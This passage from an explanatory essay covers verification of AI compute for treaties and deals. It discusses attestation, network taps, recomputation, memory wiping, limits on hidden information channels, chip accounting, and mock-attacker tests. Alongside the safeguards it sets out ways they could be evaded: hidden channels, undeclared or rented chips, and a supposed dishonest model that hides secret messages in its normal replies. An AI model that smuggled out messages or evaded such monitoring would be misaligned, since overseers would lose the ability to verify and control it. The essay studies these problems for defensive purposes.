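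This is good enough for many treaties, but a negotiator may need to rule out a much smaller share. Cankaya considers a data centre with 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, checked with zero-knowledge proofs instead of a sealed room. With 100 chips producing proofs for a fairly small language model, B could check about 11,000 requests a day. If every check passed for a day, violations would be limited to 0.028 per cent of requests, which is still almost 5 million. If a second model made 5,000 of A's decisions each day, the checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance per day of finding one of them, and about a 70 per cent chance over a year. Sampling could therefore catch a second model that A used constantly, but probably not one that A used for a single deal.

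### Chips that only one side trusts

Attestation depends on a manufacturer that both sides trust, and Cankaya doubts that rival states can find one. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore lets each side use its own chips and watch everything the other side's chips send out.

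B's network tap, for example, could smuggle out A's secrets. To prevent this, an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives A a copy of everything the tap sends. A recomputes the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. A then passes the signal on through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light. Another splitter returns a copy of the cleaned signal to B's tap, so B can check that A didn't change the hashes.

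The sealed room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. They all receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room until they agree. B may need to repeat the calculation on fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A simple device that B trusts gives these chips the inputs but withholds the output that A reported, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

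Cankaya's claim that mutually trusted chips are unnecessary is convincing in this limited sense, though nobody has yet tested the whole design. Each side still needs some trusted chips of its own, and both have to inspect the splitters. They must also rely heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, how the cables run, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Two governments might pay for this to support a treaty, but it would make little sense for a single delivery contract.

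### Spare capacity on declared machines

A declared machine could also do secret work between declared jobs. B can look for this by comparing how much the chips could have produced with how much is in the records. If a group of chips could have generated a billion tokens in a day and the records account for 600 million, B should ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the day. They may have been idle, since customers don't send requests at a constant rate.

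Memory wiping gives stronger evidence. B fills all of a machine's memory with random data that A can't compress, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and A hides a model with 27 billion weights, the model takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each question has a 5.4 per cent chance of checking memory occupied by the model instead of the random data, and 100 questions have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding missing data.

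A could store the missing data on another machine and fetch it when asked, but this would be slower. A computer reads its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds and needs one or two microseconds to get data from a neighbour. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably detect this difference between servers, so for now it may be safer to disconnect the machine during the test. He estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of machines would take tens of minutes, and wiping the disks several hours. A could reload the hidden model after the wipe, but the model would have to pass through a tap.

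Some hidden work might still escape all these checks, so another approach is to make it useless by keeping its results from leaving the machine. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted calculation predicts each token that leaves. The part it can't predict sets an upper limit on how much information a secret job could send out.

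How low this limit has to be depends on what A wants to send. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, A would need almost 14 years to send the 27 billion weights of a secretly trained model at 16 bits each. But a 100-word message would take about five seconds, and accepting or refusing an offer takes only one bit. A limit that makes secret training pointless would therefore barely hinder a second model that makes A's decisions.

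### Cost and false alarms

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. One reader who commented on Cankaya's working paper argued that the cost would be much higher. To repeat a calculation exactly, every part of the software has to give the same result each time, and any update might break this. Companies would pay this cost for honest work too, so they would have a strong incentive to move their work to unmonitored machines.

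Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), he exactly reproduced the outputs of several types of NVIDIA chip in software, without identical chips. The inspector needs to know details such as how many requests were processed together, because these affect how the chip rounds its sums. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the previous ones and one sample is much harder to check quickly. An agent's decisions are inference, so this reply answers most of the objection for a negotiator, although the demonstration software was slow.

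Another reader worried about false alarms. Deciding whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose often takes judgement, and the proposed system would leave much of this to AI inspectors. If they wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 11,000 checks a day, B would get about 4,000 false alarms a year, and A could hope that B would dismiss a real violation as another false alarm. Cankaya acknowledges that the two sides need an agreed way to tell whether an alarm came from cheating or a fault. The problem is smaller for a rule such as "only W may run on these machines", because computers can check it without judging anyone's purpose.

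A third reader pointed out that the proposal covers only dishonest people, not an honest owner with a dishonest model. A model that sent secret messages inside its normal replies would pass every hash check. The threat of punishment might not deter it either, if it didn't care what happened after getting caught.

### Hardware that nobody declared

All of this applies only to machines that B knows about. One reader objected that the scheme needs, at a minimum, a trusted way to track chips, because a government could secretly build data centres with the help of its companies. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but said he had left it out of scope because he expected the solutions to be more political than technical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which presents a design for network taps, also leaves undeclared computing out of scope.

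Supporters of compute accounting point out that the most advanced chips are hard to make in secret. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print these chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the chips themselves. Inspectors could in principle count them as they leave the factories. The same post cites the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. That precedent is encouraging for large data centres, but a server is much easier to hide than a missile, and counting new chips does little to account for those already sold.

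Suppose A owns 10,000 chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them, which leaves 100. If training a leading model takes 100 days on all 10,000 chips, it would take more than 27 years on the missing 100. So for a treaty against training such models, 99 per cent is an excellent result.

If a party has 10,000 chips, accounting for 99 per cent of them does almost nothing to support a promise that W alone makes A's decisions, because 100 chips remain unaccounted for. Fan and colleagues' model with 27 billion weights needed only one graphics processor, so those 100 chips could run 100 such models. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could also hold one of the largest current models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.99 per cent of the chips, the one they missed would be enough to run a second model.

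A doesn't need its own chip, because it can rent one abroad or send questions to another company's model. Small models also run on laptops and phones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that inspectors could verify rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons. A manager at A can also overrule W without using any AI.

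B may still be willing to sign, since in the earlier example it needed only a 50 per cent chance that W would be in charge. But because almost any party could run a second model, B would have to base its estimate on A's motives and reputation, much as it would without the stocktake.

Narrowing the negative claim is often better. In the design deal, B could send its plans, encrypted, to a few monitored machines in one room, the only machines with the key. A's other machines would never receive the plans, so B wouldn't need to know how many there were. B would only have to account for the machines in that room and everything that left it.

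The limit on hidden channels would have to be far stricter there, because at 1,000 bits per second a one-megabyte plan could leak in just over two hours. Cankaya has the same problem with his sealed room, where he thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. He considers such strict protection practical only because the room might hold as few as three racks of servers. An agent that worked on B's plans could perhaps run in a room that size.

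### How ready the tools are

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a meeting in May 2026 of more than 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations. It describes proving which version of a model is running as apparently feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The evidence that nothing else is running is much less mature:

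| Means | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which model a machine loaded | Available, but typically unsuitable for the largest models and weak against physical attacks |
| Network taps | What data crossed the boundary | Ordinary taps are on the market, but engineers still have to test the version for rivals |
| Recomputation | That sampled work was what A declared | Prototypes for inference; training is harder |
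| Power sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips did | Early research |
| Memory wiping | That no other model was in memory during the test | First experiments |
| A complete list of chips | That no machines are missing | Outside the scope of the tap designs |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. For fifteen of them, a major provider already runs the basic technology commercially. This rating covers only whether the technology exists, not how well it resists cheating. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate when the organisation running the model is a highly capable state. The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

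The ratings assume that a commercial provider serves the model, and Ansari treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. In a negotiation, organisation A may both run the model and want to cheat, and it can put a second model on any hardware it likes.

### What a test would have to show

Cankaya asks whether a team of mock attackers could run undeclared work on monitored machines at a significant scale and get the results out. The test for a negotiator should drop the scale condition, because one small model and a few bits of output may be enough.

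Researchers could give one team a monitored data centre and a series of deals to carry out. In a random half of the trials, this team would secretly let a second model make some of the decisions. A second team would use the taps, recomputation, memory tests and inspections, and then say which trials had involved a second model.

In the earlier example, where A lost 40 if B caught it, B needed at least a 40 per cent chance of catching a substitution. The inspectors would have to do at least that well against a model that fits on one chip, while raising few false alarms. Suppose one party in ten cheats and the inspectors catch 40 per cent of the cheats. If they also accuse 5 per cent of the honest parties, more than half of their accusations will be false. If they accuse only 1 per cent of the honest parties, fewer than one in five accusations will be false.

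Some trials should let the first team put its second model anywhere a real party could, such as on a rented server abroad or a manager's laptop. If the inspectors did well on site but no better than chance elsewhere, B could rely on compute accounting only when a promise concerns what happens in one room. B would need a gate that acts only on W's signature to cover anything A could do from outside that room.
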